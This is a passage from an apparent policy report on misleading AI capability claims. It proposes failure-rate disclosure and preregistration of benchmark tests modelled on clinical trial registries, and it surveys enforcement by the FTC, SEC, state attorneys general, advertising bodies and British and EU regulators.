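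Another proposal would adapt the fair balance rule from drug advertising to AI. A developer that advertises an ability would have to state its known failure rate and main type of failure about as prominently as the ability itself. The maker of the robot Marlo 2, for example, could write "Loads a dishwasher in 18 of 40 attempts. Most failures are dropped glasses." A narrator who praises the robot aloud should also say that it drops glasses.

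Horizon Brands advertised that the AI in its baby monitor could detect crying, laughing and movement. Katten's *NAD Signals Increased Scrutiny of AI Advertising Claims* reports that the company's internal tests found an accuracy of about 78 percent for crying and 89 percent for laughing, and that the system worked only at certain distances with the baby in the picture. NAD recommended clear and conspicuous disclosure of these functional limits. An accuracy figure of 78 percent, however, does not separate missed cries from false alarms, and a tired parent would care much more about missed cries. A developer that discloses a failure rate should therefore state which kind of error it measures.

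A rule requiring developers to disclose failure rates works well for a product with one job. It is much harder to apply to a general-purpose model, whose failure rate varies by task and type of user. A single overall rate would mean little, and a list of thousands would be too long to be useful. The best available answer is to require failure rates only for the tasks a developer advertises. A developer that advertises help with contracts would have to disclose the failure rate for contracts, but not for poetry. Claims such as "Helps with any task" would remain a problem because there is no sensible rate to disclose for them.

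People may also disagree about which failure is the main one. A model that summarises patients' notes might often leave out a minor detail and very occasionally give the wrong dose, and a hospital would rather know about the wrong doses. Developers should name the most harmful failure they know of that is likely to occur in ordinary use, and add the most common one if it is different. In the United States, this part of the rule would be easier to challenge than the requirement to disclose the failure rate, because choosing the worst failure involves judgement and counting failures mostly doesn't.

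A duty to disclose known failures also gives developers a reason not to look for them. A company that tested its model on 1,000 contracts would have to publish the failures it found, while a rival that tested nothing would have nothing to report. The duty therefore has to be paired with the requirement to hold evidence before making a claim, so that the rival could not advertise its model for contracts. Even then, developers will know little about failures in uses they never tested or advertised, so customers with such a use will need to run their own trial first.

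## Registering tests in advance and reporting every result

A developer can state beside its score that it tested six variants, but readers can't tell whether it really tested 60. Medicine had the same problem with drug trials and responded with registration. Whoever runs a trial publishes a dated record of the plan and the main measure before anyone knows the result.

### How medicine registers a trial

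The American register is a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov. A 2007 law requires the company, university or researcher responsible for a trial to take these steps.

1. **Check whether the law applies.** It generally covers studies that give people a drug or device regulated by the FDA, if the study has a link to the United States, such as an American site. Phase 1 trials are exempt, as McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data* explains.
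2. **Register the plan.** This is due within 21 days of enrolling the first person, according to the National Law Review. The entry gives the trial's purpose and design, the treatment, the planned number of participants, the expected finishing date and the outcomes the trial will measure. It marks one or more as primary, meaning that they decide whether the treatment worked.
3. **Post the results.** These are due within a year of the last participant's final visit for the primary outcome. They must include secondary outcomes and harmful events. Foley & Lardner's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026) notes that the duty applies to good and bad results alike, whether or not the product wins approval.
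4. **Correct any failure.** The FDA first sends a private warning (a pre-notice), then a formal notice. Anyone who hasn't fixed the problem 30 days after the formal notice faces a fine of up to $15,107 a day, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA sends notices to more than 2200 sponsors*. A full year at that rate would cost about $5.5 million.

Some sponsors can get a certificate that delays the results by up to two more years. A journal article doesn't satisfy the law. The Bennett Institute, an Oxford research group that monitors late results, gives one reason in *About the FDAAA Compliance Tracker*: journals often let authors misreport the outcomes they had promised to measure.

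### What happened to the antidepressant trials

The best evidence on selective reporting comes from comparing the FDA's records of drug trials with what medical journals published. Companies must register with the FDA, separately from the public website, every trial they intend to use to get a drug approved. They must set their methods beforehand and later submit the results, including raw data. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) made this comparison for 12 antidepressants in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*.

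The FDA's files contained 74 trials with 12,564 patients. The agency judged 38 of the trials (51 percent) positive. Journals published 51 of the trials and presented 48 of those (94 percent) as positive. Of the 36 trials that the FDA did not consider positive, journals never published 22, presented 11 as positive, and reported only three in line with the FDA's judgment.

Selective reporting also made the drugs look stronger. The effect size here is the difference between the average results on the drug and on a placebo, divided by the typical spread between patients. It was 0.31 in the FDA's files and 0.41 in the journals, which is 32 percent higher. The FDA's figures for only the published trials gave 0.37. So roughly 0.06 of the increase came from leaving out trials and 0.04 from papers that reported better numbers than the FDA had. A register that listed every trial but let researchers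 change the measure afterwards would have fixed only the problem of missing trials.

Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had held papers back or journals had rejected them. Either way, the companies gave the FDA a full account because approval depended on it, but doctors saw only part of it. The FDA's files did little to correct this at the time, so a confidential register can protect a regulator and still leave everyone else misinformed. For the eight older drugs, the researchers had to get copies of the files from colleagues who had used freedom of information law.

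In a 2022 follow-up, *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues looked at four newer drugs approved between 2008 and 2013.

| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in the FDA's files | 74 | 30 |
| Positive, according to the FDA | about half | half |
| Negative trials that journals reported as negative | 11% | 47% |
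| Effect size in the FDA's files | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Effect size in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Inflation | 32% | about 21% |

(The 11 percent is 4 of 37, because the 2022 paper counts one more of the older trials as negative.)

Reporting improved a lot between the two groups of drugs, and public registration became normal over the same period. In the 2022 paper's trial list, all 22 of the newer trials with a public registry number reached a journal in some form. Six of the eight without a number never did, and all six were negative. This suggests that registration helped but doesn't prove it, since the unregistered trials may have been older. Lawsuits and bad publicity had also made hiding results riskier, and the study covers only one kind of drug.

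Registration also didn't stop every distortion. Two registered trials of desvenlafaxine each failed. The company published them only in a combined paper, which used a different method of handling patients who dropped out and led with a positive result. Readers could have spotted the switch by comparing the paper with the original plan, but most doctors don't make that comparison.

### Late results and no fines

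Compliance with the 2007 law has been poor. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results on time for 41 percent of the trials, and on time or late for 64 percent. Compliance had not improved for more than a year, and the researchers thought this was probably because regulators were not enforcing the law.

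Results can go missing for reasons other than concealment. DeVito and colleagues found that companies were better at reporting results than universities and other non-commercial sponsors, and that sponsors with many trials were far better at it than those with few. If hiding bad news were the main cause, we would expect companies to be worse at reporting, since they have the most to lose. Much of the problem may be that small research teams have no one whose job is to file the results.

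Seven years later, the FDA found that 29.6 percent of the trials very likely to fall under the law still had no results on the site. That is lower than the 36 percent missing in 2019, but the two counts used different methods, so the improvement may not be real. In March 2026, the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that the average time to post results was still over a year for new drugs approved from 2016 to 2024.

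The FDA had issued 232 pre-notices since 2013 and only eight formal notices since 2021, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* (April 2026). The agency's tracking page showed no fines in the previous five years (RAPS, *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*). When a campaign group petitioned for fines, the FDA refused, citing its discretion, but agreed to publish its pre-notices (Citeline, *Clinical Trial Reporting*). In October, it sent two more noncompliance letters, to the drug companies Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

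A weakly enforced register is still worth having. Most sponsors eventually post their results, and outsiders can name the ones that don't, because the register shows which trials lack results. But withholding something a company needs, as the FDA can withhold approval, seems to secure complete reporting much better than threatening fines that are never imposed.

### What AI testers already write down

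Parts of this system exist in AI testing. One of STREAM's criteria is whether the developer registered, before testing, which results would change its conclusions. This is close to registering evidence of risk, since the developer would have to commit to what counts as an alarming score. None of the three reports that Reed and colleagues graded met this criterion.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) also lists analysis choices not specified in advance among the threats to a trial's conclusions. The international network's advice on logging changes and the disclosures in Evaluation Cards would help too. But a plan kept in a company's own files, or a disclosure made after the results are in, doesn't give outsiders a dated record to check the results against.

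### A proposed register of AI tests

The design below is a proposal, not existing law.

The duty to register would cover tests whose results a large developer plans to quote in public or use in deciding whether to release a model. This follows the FDA's rule on trials that a company intends to use for approval. Developers test their models constantly, often automatically during training, and registering every run would make the useful entries hard to find.

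If developers had to register only the tests they intended to quote, one could run a test, like the score and say it had only just decided to quote it. Developers would therefore have to label any score not registered beforehand "unregistered" wherever they advertise it, much as MLPerf's rules require the label "unverified". They could still publish surprising discoveries the same day. Small developers would not have to register and could use the label for free. For release decisions, the safety report would list the registry number of every test used as evidence.

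**What to record.** Each entry would state:

- the benchmark, its version and the number of questions
- the variants to be tested, under code names
- the scaffold, reasoning effort, computing limit and number of attempts
- how refusals count
- the main measure, and the rule for choosing between variants
- any earlier runs on the same benchmark
- for a test of dangerous abilities, the score that would change the release decision

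A public body that sells no models, such as a national standards agency, should hold the register. The register's staff should review the quality of results, as the National Library of Medicine does for ClinicalTrials.gov.

Each registration would immediately make public the developer's name, the subject of the test, the registration date and the due date for results. The rest would stay sealed until the developer launches the model, the developer quotes a score, or six months pass after registration, whichever comes first. Medicine's one-year deadline would be too slow because many AI models have successors by then. Publishing the due date would let outsiders tell when a result is late. ClinicalTrials.gov doesn't show which trials the law covers, so the Bennett Institute has to infer this from other data before it can call a result late.

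Developers could add to a registry entry but never delete anything from it. Each addition would include the date, the reason for it and a statement of which results the developer had already seen.

### From registration to a published score

In an invented example, a company wants to advertise its new model, Heron 2, to importers. It picks a test called TariffBench, in which a model reads a description of goods and must give the right customs code. An independent group keeps the test's two sets of 400 questions secret.

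| Date | Entry in the register |
|---|---|
| 2 March | Plan: test variants A, B and C on set 1, with one attempt per question at high effort. Refusals count as wrong. The best variant then takes set 2, and the company will advertise that score. No earlier runs. |
| 6 March | A gets 284 of 400 right (71%). |
| 7 March | Change: the company stops B after 250 questions because it costs too much to run. B had 180 right (72%). The company had seen the results for A and B. |
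| 9 March | C gets 312 of 400 right (78%). The company drops A. |
| 12 March | C gets 300 of 400 right on set 2 (75%). |
| 2 April | The company launches C as Heron 2, and the full entry opens. |

The launch post reports a score of 75 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 71 to 79, and links to the register entry. Without the register, the company could have advertised 78 percent and never told customers about A or B.

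The drop from 78 to 75 is small enough to be chance, but some decline was likely. If the three variants were equally good and their scores varied independently, picking the highest scorer would add just under 2 points on average. Retesting C on the second set removes that advantage.

Cost is a fair reason to drop a variant, and the entry lets readers check that B didn't also perform very badly. If the register also kept each variant's answers, statisticians could measure the correlation between variants, which Yang and Chen had to assume.

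If the test measured dangerous abilities, readers of the same entry would instead want to know the highest of the three scores and whether the company had dropped a variant because its score was alarming.

### Running the test before registering it

The proposal's weakest point is that a developer can run a public benchmark in secret, sometimes within minutes, and register only if it likes the score. A drug company would find this much harder, since a trial needs patients, doctors and months of work. Medicine's 21-day grace period for registering trials does little harm for the same reason, but an AI developer could finish hundreds of tests in that time, so registration would have to come before the first question is run.

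The entry would at least make the developer state whether it had run the test before. Developers can now hide earlier runs by staying silent, but they would then have to lie on a dated public record, and a former employee or a leaked log could expose the lie. That should deter some companies. The entry would also help honest teams that might otherwise forget a discarded variant or talk themselves into a more flattering measure.

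A better remedy is for an outside evaluator to hold the questions, as in the Heron example. The developer can't take the test without the evaluator's help, so the evaluator can count every attempt. The evaluator has to be independent in practice. OpenAI could see most of the FrontierMath problems, so Epoch AI's records alone could not have shown how often OpenAI had tried them. The evaluator also has to know who is submitting, or a developer could enter extra variants through a partner.

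Holding back test questions doesn't stop a developer from practising on similar ones. If the practice makes the model better at new customs questions, importers benefit too. But if it only teaches the model the test's format, the score will still overstate the model's ability, and no register would reveal that.

### Secrets, dangerous details and spoiled questions

Competitors could learn from a registered plan that a model is coming and what it is for. Sealing the details solves most of this problem. The developer could even keep the plan file and deposit only a digital fingerprint, a short string of characters that a program calculates from the file. Changing even a comma in the file would change the string, so when the developer publishes the file, anyone can check that it hasn't been altered.

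A developer could still get around fingerprints by depositing 20 sealed plans, each predicting a different result or naming a different main measure, and opening only the one that turned out well. The register should therefore number all of a developer's entries and require the developer to open every one on time. It should also keep a copy of each plan, because a developer can't be made to open a file it claims to have lost.

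Some test details should never become public, such as questions about how to make a pathogen more dangerous. The public part of the entry could instead give the general subject, the number of questions and, unless it is also sensitive, the score that would trigger safeguards. A government AI institute could hold the rest and confirm that the developer followed its plan.

Publishing the questions would risk contamination, so the register should hold only a cryptographic hash of the question set. Testing a model on the developer's computers also exposes the questions to the developer. The evaluator can retire questions after a few uses, forbid the developer to keep copies, or run the model on the evaluator's machines. The last option protects the questions best, but it requires the developer to trust the evaluator with the model's weights, which are worth far more than the questions.

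### Leaderboards that keep every score

Leaderboards could adopt part of the proposal without waiting for a law. Arena, for example, could publish every variant's score after a model launches, as Singh and colleagues asked. Developers could still use the votes to find their best model, but readers would see how many variants each developer had tried.

Some developers would probably respond by moving early tests in-house, and Arena's users would lose the chance to try those models. A developer might also fear headlines about a poor score for an experimental model it never meant to sell. Publishing the scores under code names, clearly marked as discarded variants, would reduce the embarrassment while still showing how many variants were tested.

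Medical journals set an encouraging precedent in 2004, when a committee of leading editors announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance. The next year, registrations rose by 73 percent in five months. But the policy works only while editors enforce it, and Turner and colleagues report that many journals claiming to follow it still publish trials registered late or not at all. Of 1,091 trials linked to California universities that finished between 2014 and 2017, researchers had registered only 64 percent in advance, according to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*. A leaderboard would have the same trouble if it waived its registration rule for a famous model, and the pressure to do so would be greatest in the week of a big launch.

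## Who enforces the rules, and with what powers

No American agency has the specific job of checking AI capability claims, but several can act against misleading ones under laws on advertising, share sales or unfair competition. The FTC has brought more than a dozen cases over AI claims, but it has little power to make a company pay for a first offence.

### How the FTC brings a case

The FTC Act prohibits deceptive practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something material, whether through a false statement or an omission. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money. The FTC's overview of its powers (2025) sets out the enforcement steps.

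1. **Investigation.** Staff usually work in private. They can demand documents, testimony and written answers, including from companies abroad.
2. **Complaint.** The commissioners can issue one if they have "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law.
3. **Settlement or trial.** A company that settles accepts an order without admitting liability, and the public gets 30 days to comment. A company that fights appears before the agency's own judge. It can then appeal to the commissioners and after that to a federal court.
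4. **Order.** The company must stop the practice. Orders often last 20 years.
5. **Penalty for breach.** If the company breaks the order, a court can fine it up to $53,088 per violation, the maximum in eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025).

The FTC can also seek an injunction directly in federal court. It has occasionally made a company correct the public's mistaken beliefs. In the 1970s it required the maker of Listerine to state, in about $10 million of advertising, that the mouthwash would not prevent colds.

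The FTC could also find out how many variants developers test, which outsiders can't. It can order companies to answer written questions even when it suspects no offence, and it can publish some of the answers. In 2025 it opened an inquiry into how Alphabet, Meta, Snap, OpenAI and others assess the risks of chatbots that children use as companions (Benesch, *One Year In, FTC’s “Operation AI Comply” Continues Under New Administration*, 2025). It could ask the same companies for every benchmark run behind their last launch. The penalty for ignoring such an order is only $698 a day, so if a large company refused, the FTC would need a court to enforce the order.

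### Why a first offence often carries no fine

A company can owe the FTC a civil penalty if it does one of three things:

- breaks an order that already binds it
- knowingly breaks a specific FTC rule, such as the one on telemarketing
- does something it knows the FTC has condemned in a litigated case against somebody else

The FTC usually can't seek civil penalties from a developer for its first misleading benchmark table. No FTC rule deals with capability claims. The FTC can also seek penalties from a company that knowingly does what the agency has already found unlawful in another company's case, but only if that case went through a contested hearing, so settlements such as Workado's don't count.

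Getting refunds for customers is also difficult. For decades the FTC asked federal courts for the money directly, but the Supreme Court ended that in 2021. Unless a specific law or rule applies, the FTC must now win an order before its own judge, then sue in federal court and prove that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

In March 2026 a federal appeals court blocked the first of those steps for deceptive advertising. Intuit had advertised a free version of TurboTax that was available only to people with "simple tax returns", which most taxpayers don't have. The FTC's judge and commissioners found the advertisements deceptive. *Intuit, Incorporated v. Federal Trade Commission* (Jones, 2026) set the FTC's order aside on constitutional grounds. Judge Jones reasoned that deceptive advertising claims closely resemble old court actions for fraud and deceit,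 so a court has to hear them. The ruling came four years after the FTC's complaint and didn't settle whether the advertisements had misled anyone.

The court covers only Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, but its ruling could protect companies based elsewhere. A company may appeal an FTC order wherever it does business or used the disputed practice. Intuit, which is based in California, appealed to this court, and an AI developer with customers in Texas could do the same.

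The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) decided not to ask the Supreme Court to review the Fifth Circuit's ruling. It called the ruling narrow and said the FTC can still bring these claims in federal court. But Cooley's *Fifth Circuit Holds FTC Adjudication of Deceptive Advertising Claims Is Unconstitutional* (2026) notes that an injunction is available only when a company is breaking the law or about to. A developer that has already taken down a misleading video may therefore have little to fear from a federal court case.

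The FTC could avoid much of this by writing a rule on capability claims. A company that knowingly broke the rule could then owe a penalty for its first violation, and customers could get refunds whether or not the company knew. Before starting, the FTC would need reason to believe that the misleading practices are prevalent. It would also have to offer hearings with some cross-examination, which makes rulemaking slow for an industry that changes quickly.

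### What the FTC has done about AI claims

In September 2024 the FTC announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply. Three concerned schemes that promised easy income from AI-run online shops. The others were against DoNotPay, the "robot lawyer" company, and Rytr, whose writing tool could produce customer reviews. By May 2026 the total had reached 13, according to DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026). "AI washing" means exaggerating what a product's AI does, or whether it has any. Fleischaker's *“Operation AI Comply” 2 Years Later* (2026) gives more than a dozen cases for 2025 alone, which doesn't fit that count. The figure is probably the total for the whole period.

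The table shows how six of the cases ended. The details for DoNotPay and Evolv come from Everything PR's *What Is Operation AI Comply?* (2026).

| Company | What it claimed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | Its service worked like a human lawyer | Paid $193,000 and had to notify past subscribers |
| Evolv | AI made its weapons scanners better | Paid nothing, but some schools could cancel their contracts |
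| Workado | Its detector was 98 percent accurate | Paid nothing, but needs evidence for future claims |
| Growth Cave | Software would do nearly all the work of running an online course | $48.6 million in judgments, partly suspended |
| Air AI | Its products would bring buyers large earnings | $18 million judgment, of which it pays $50,000 |
| Cox Media Group and two others | AI could target advertisements using overheard conversations | Paid $930,000 |

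The biggest judgments involved promises of income. One likely reason is that the FTC has specific rules on business opportunities and telemarketing, which give it a direct way to seek money. It accused Air AI of breaking both. The amount collected can be far smaller than the judgment, and Air AI's operators, who couldn't pay theirs in full, will pay less than 0.3 percent of it.

The Growth Cave case is the closest of these to a misleading demonstration. The company said its software would "automate nearly 100% of the process", but users had to upload advertisements, set appointments and write messages themselves, according to DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving “AI-washing”* (2026).

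#### Claims made to businesses

Seven of the last eight FTC cases that DLA Piper counted involved claims made to other businesses. AI developers, which sell much of their product to companies, therefore can't assume that the FTC will ignore claims made to business buyers.

In the latest case, the FTC alleged that from 2023 Cox offered small businesses a service called Active Listening. Cox and two smaller marketing firms said AI would pick up relevant conversations through phones and other smart devices, and that the people overheard had agreed to this. According to the FTC, the companies collected no voice data, but bought email lists from data brokers and resold them at a markup.

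The FTC (2026) announced the final orders on 27 August. Cox paid $880,000 and the other two companies paid $25,000 each, and none admitted wrongdoing. PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* (2026) describes the less visible terms of the orders, which last 20 years. Like Workado, the companies must keep any evidence that contradicts their claims, and must do so until five years after they last make them. They must produce records within ten days of a written request, and FTC staff may pose as customers to check on them. A company that had deliberately discarded bad benchmark results could not comply with such an order.

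The two smaller firms also faced a charge of supplying Cox with misleading sales material. An AI developer that gives its resellers a misleading slide deck could face the same charge.

#### The Rytr reversal

In December 2025 the FTC's two commissioners set aside the agency's order banning Rytr from selling a service that writes reviews. Their *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* concluded that the agency had never alleged that customers published false reviews, and that the ban burdened innovation. The decision protects developers from some liability for what customers do with a tool, but the commissioners said companies should still answer for deceiving people about what their AI can do.

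#### No case over a leading developer's benchmark

None of the cases in these accounts concerns a benchmark score or a demonstration by a leading AI developer. Most of the targets were small companies, and many of the claims were plainly false or untested. An enforcer bringing a case over scaffolds or hidden variants would need technical experts and would face a much richer opponent. The absence of such cases is therefore little evidence of whether leading developers' claims are accurate. NAD, the advertising industry's self-regulatory body, looked into Google's Gemini video and Apple's advertising of its AI features.

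### When the audience is investors

Securities law applies when a company misleads people who buy its shares or fund it privately. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can seek fines and repayment, investors can sue for their losses, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges if the deception was deliberate.

Presto Automation, then listed on Nasdaq, sold a voice system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto had told investors the system eliminated the need for human order-taking, although people had to step in on the vast majority of orders. Presto also had not disclosed that another company owned the technology it first used. The SEC ordered Presto to stop such violations but imposed no fine, partly because of the company's poor finances.

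CBS News' *Former nate CEO who used human workers instead of AI* reports that the shopping start-up Nate raised $40 million by telling investors that AI completed purchases in its app. Prosecutors in New York charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with fraud in April 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines made the purchases by hand. It also alleges that Saniger restricted access to a dashboard showing how many purchases were automated, and told staff that the figure was a trade secret. These are allegations, but they show that the evidence in such a case is likely to be in internal records like the dashboard, from which investors could have learned more than from demonstrations.

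Securities law can cover claims in a product launch post, because developers often use the same post to impress both customers and investors. It doesn't compensate customers who bought the product but no shares.

### Competitors, states and NAD

A competitor can sue over false advertising under the Lanham Act, a federal law, if the advertising cost it sales or damaged its reputation. *ONY v. Cornerstone*, the case about treatments for premature babies, included a legal claim of this kind. The competitor has to prove that the advertisement is false, or that it is literally true but misleads buyers, which usually takes a survey. Showing that the advertiser had no evidence isn't enough, but if the advertisement cites tests, the competitor can win by showing that those tests don't support what it says. A court can then order the advertiser to stop and to pay damages or hand over profits.

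Rival AI developers are well placed to bring these cases because they have the staff and computers to repeat a benchmark. They may be reluctant if the benchmark results they published when launching their own models would fail the same checks.

Under state consumer law, state attorneys general can ask a court for refunds and penalties on a first offence, a power the FTC largely lacks. Cooley expects the FTC to refer more cases to them. Texas brought the Pieces Technologies case over error rates in hospital software. In September 2026 it won a partial ruling against TikTok, partly over claims about how well a "Restricted Mode" kept unsuitable material from children, according to the *Wiley Consumer Protection Download* (2026). A claim about what a filter can catch is very close to an AI capability claim. State enforcement is uneven because priorities and resources differ, so the same advertisement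 may bring a lawsuit in one state but not in another.

The National Advertising Division (NAD) takes complaints from competitors and also monitors advertising itself. The advertiser has to show that its claims have support, so a competitor can win more easily at NAD than in court. NAD's recommendations aren't legally binding, but regulators and claimants' lawyers read them, and NAD can refer a company to the FTC if it refuses to cooperate. Fleischaker lists misleading demonstrations among NAD's recurring concerns about AI advertising.

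### Britain and the European Union

In Britain, anyone can complain to the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA). Its code requires advertisers to hold documentary evidence for their claims and forbids them to exaggerate what a product can do. The law blog MediaWrites describes an October 2023 ruling on an Instagram advertisement for a photo app, which showed a blurred picture beside a sharp one with the words "Enhance your Photos with AI". The ASA ruled the advertisement misleading because the app's maker gave no evidence that the app could produce such a result. A robot video could be ruled misleading for the same reason if the advertiser has no record of its takes.

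The ASA can have an advertisement withdrawn but can't fine anyone. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), a government regulator, has been able to decide without going to court that a company has misled consumers, and to fine it up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover.

The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading statements and omissions that are likely to change an average consumer's decision. National authorities and courts enforce it. They can require a company to prove a factual claim and can treat the claim as false if the company doesn't. When several countries act together against a widespread breach, the maximum fine must be at least 4 percent of the company's turnover in those countries. Italy's competition authority used these rules in June 2025 to investigate whether DeepSeek had warned users clearly enough that its model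 can produce false information. It later closed the case after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings.

These British and European consumer laws don't protect business buyers in the same way. Businesses rely on separate, generally weaker rules on misleading advertising, so a firm choosing a model for its staff has less protection than a person buying a subscription.

| Who acts | Who can complain or sue | What they must show | Remedy |
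|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | Anyone can report a claim, but only the FTC can sue | The claim is likely to mislead reasonable customers on a material point | Orders and injunctions, with money mainly through settlements or specific rules |
| SEC and prosecutors | Anyone can report a claim, and investors can sue separately | A material misstatement or omission to investors, made deliberately if the case is criminal | Fines, repayment and prison |
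| Courts, under the Lanham Act | Competitors that lost sales or reputation | The claim is false or misleads buyers | Injunctions, damages and profits |
| State attorneys general | Anyone can report a claim, and many states let customers sue | A deceptive practice under state law | Injunctions, refunds and penalties |
| NAD | Competitors and members of the public | The advertiser lacks support for its claim | A published recommendation |
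| ASA | Anyone | The advertiser lacks evidence, or the advertisement misleads | Withdrawal and bad publicity |
| CMA | Anyone can report a claim | A misleading statement or omission likely to affect consumers' decisions | Orders and fines of up to 10 percent of turnover |
| EU national authorities | Usually consumers, competitors and consumer groups | A misleading statement or omission likely to affect consumers' decisions | Injunctions and fines |

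### The new laws on frontier developers

Three American states have passed laws aimed at developers of the most capable models. The laws are mainly meant to prevent disasters, and they cover capability claims only when those claims relate to disaster risk.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars frontier AI developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models, or about how they manage that risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers also must not mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

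SB 53 could apply to a developer that says its model can't help anyone build a biological weapon when its own tests suggest otherwise, or to one that invents such a danger to make its model sound powerful. It doesn't apply to an inflated programming score or a staged robot video. It also exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that used too small a computing budget for its safety tests could argue that its statements were reasonable because everyone else did the same.

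New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 barred large developers from knowingly making false or materially misleading statements in or about the safety documents the act requires. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's. The attorney general can sue over false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A misleading launch video would also fall outside this act unless it dealt with safety.

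Illinois's SB 315 requires large AI developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An auditor of a company's safety work would have good reason to examine how it tested for dangerous abilities, but no obvious reason to examine its models' scores on accounting tests.

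At the federal level, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The commitments are voluntary. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that deadline, so the auditors may start work before anyone has decided what they should measure. The announcement does not extend their work to advertising.

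### Seven ways to enforce a new rule

The table compares seven ways legislators could enforce a rule on capability claims. All seven are proposals here, though regulators use versions of most of them in other fields.

| Design | Speed | Cost | How a developer could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance approval | Stops a bad claim before launch but delays every good one | High, because experts must review everything | Let friendly podcasters make the claim, or make it too vague to review |
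| Filing at first use | The regulator has the claim the same day but may not read it for weeks | Low | Bury the claim in thousands of pages, or make it only in private sales meetings |
| Random audit of evidence files | Weeks after launch | Moderate, or high if the auditor reruns the tests | Keep the bad results out of the file |
| Published letters | Days or weeks after the regulator spots a problem | Low | Ignore the letter, or reword the claim slightly |
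| Corrective notices | After a decision, so usually weeks or months | Low for the regulator | Publish the notice where few people will see it |
| Fines tied to revenue | Months or years, including appeals | High, mostly in legal fees | Make the claim through a subsidiary with little revenue |
| Protected whistleblowing | Sometimes before launch | Low, unless the state pays rewards | Let very few employees see the full results |

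Only advance approval reliably protects the first customer, but it suits AI badly. Developers change their models every few weeks, and a queue at the regulator would delay accurate claims along with misleading ones. American courts are also very suspicious of rules that require official permission to speak. Even for drug advertising, the FDA normally relies on companies to file their material when they first use it.

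Filing achieves little unless somebody reads the material. It works better with random audits, for which the Cox orders offer a useful model. The regulator would pick some filed claims at random and give each developer ten days to produce the evidence, including any results that contradict the claim. The auditor could check for omitted bad runs by comparing the file with the company's computing records, which might show, for example, that the company paid for thirty runs when the file lists only three.

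The regulator should choose the auditor, and developers should pay through a general levy. An auditor that a developer picks and pays has a reason to avoid upsetting that developer. Rerunning ordinary benchmarks need not be very expensive, but testing an agent can be.

Letters cost little and warn customers quickly, but a regulator can be wrong, and a public accusation may badly hurt a small company. The developer should get a few days to reply, and the regulator should publish the reply with the letter.

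#### How large a fine has to be

A fine deters a company that thinks only about money if the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught is more than the company would gain from a misleading claim. Suppose such a claim would earn a developer an extra $20 million, and the regulator audits one claim in ten, always detecting any that are misleading. The fine would have to exceed $200 million, because 0.1 × $200 million is $20 million. With a maximum fine of $1 million, the expected penalty is $100,000, so the developer would still expect to gain $19.9 million.

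A $200 million fine is 2 percent of revenue for a company with revenue of $10 billion, which is within what the CMA can already impose. Auditing half of all claims would bring the necessary fine down to $40 million. Real companies also care about their reputations, so smaller fines may be enough. The regulator should reserve large fines for companies that knew a claim was misleading or had done it before. Otherwise, developers might stop publishing results they weren't completely sure of. For a start-up with little revenue, the regulator could also count the money it has raised when setting the fine.

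#### Employees who know

Whistleblowers can reveal things that no audit file contains, such as a hidden operator steering a demonstration. SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers or breaches of that law, but it wouldn't protect someone who reported a faked video of a robot folding shirts. California's general employment law protects workers who report a suspected breach of any law to the government, but some states offer less protection. A new rule could protect anyone who reports a misleading capability claim, including contractors, and cancel any confidentiality agreement that forbids such reports. It could also offer rewards, as the SEC does. Rewards may attract weak or spiteful complaints, so the regulator should check a tip against the company's records before publishing anything.

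### From complaint to correction

In this invented case, a regulator can require filings, inspect evidence, publish letters and order corrections. The company, Larkfield, sells Tern 4, a model that answers customer support requests.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 3 March | Larkfield launches Tern 4 with the claim that it "resolves 91 percent of requests on its own", and files the launch post with the regulator. |
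| 10 March | A competitor complains that it tested Tern 4 and got a much lower figure. |
| 12 March | The regulator asks for the evidence file. |
| 22 March | The file arrives. Of 1,000 test requests, Tern 4 resolved 640 alone and 270 more after an employee had edited its answer. |
| 29 March | Larkfield replies that customers will have employees too. |
| 5 April | The regulator publishes its letter and Larkfield's reply. The words "on its own" are false for the 270 edited answers. |
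| 14 April | Larkfield changes the claim to "resolves 64 percent on its own, and 91 percent with an employee's help". |

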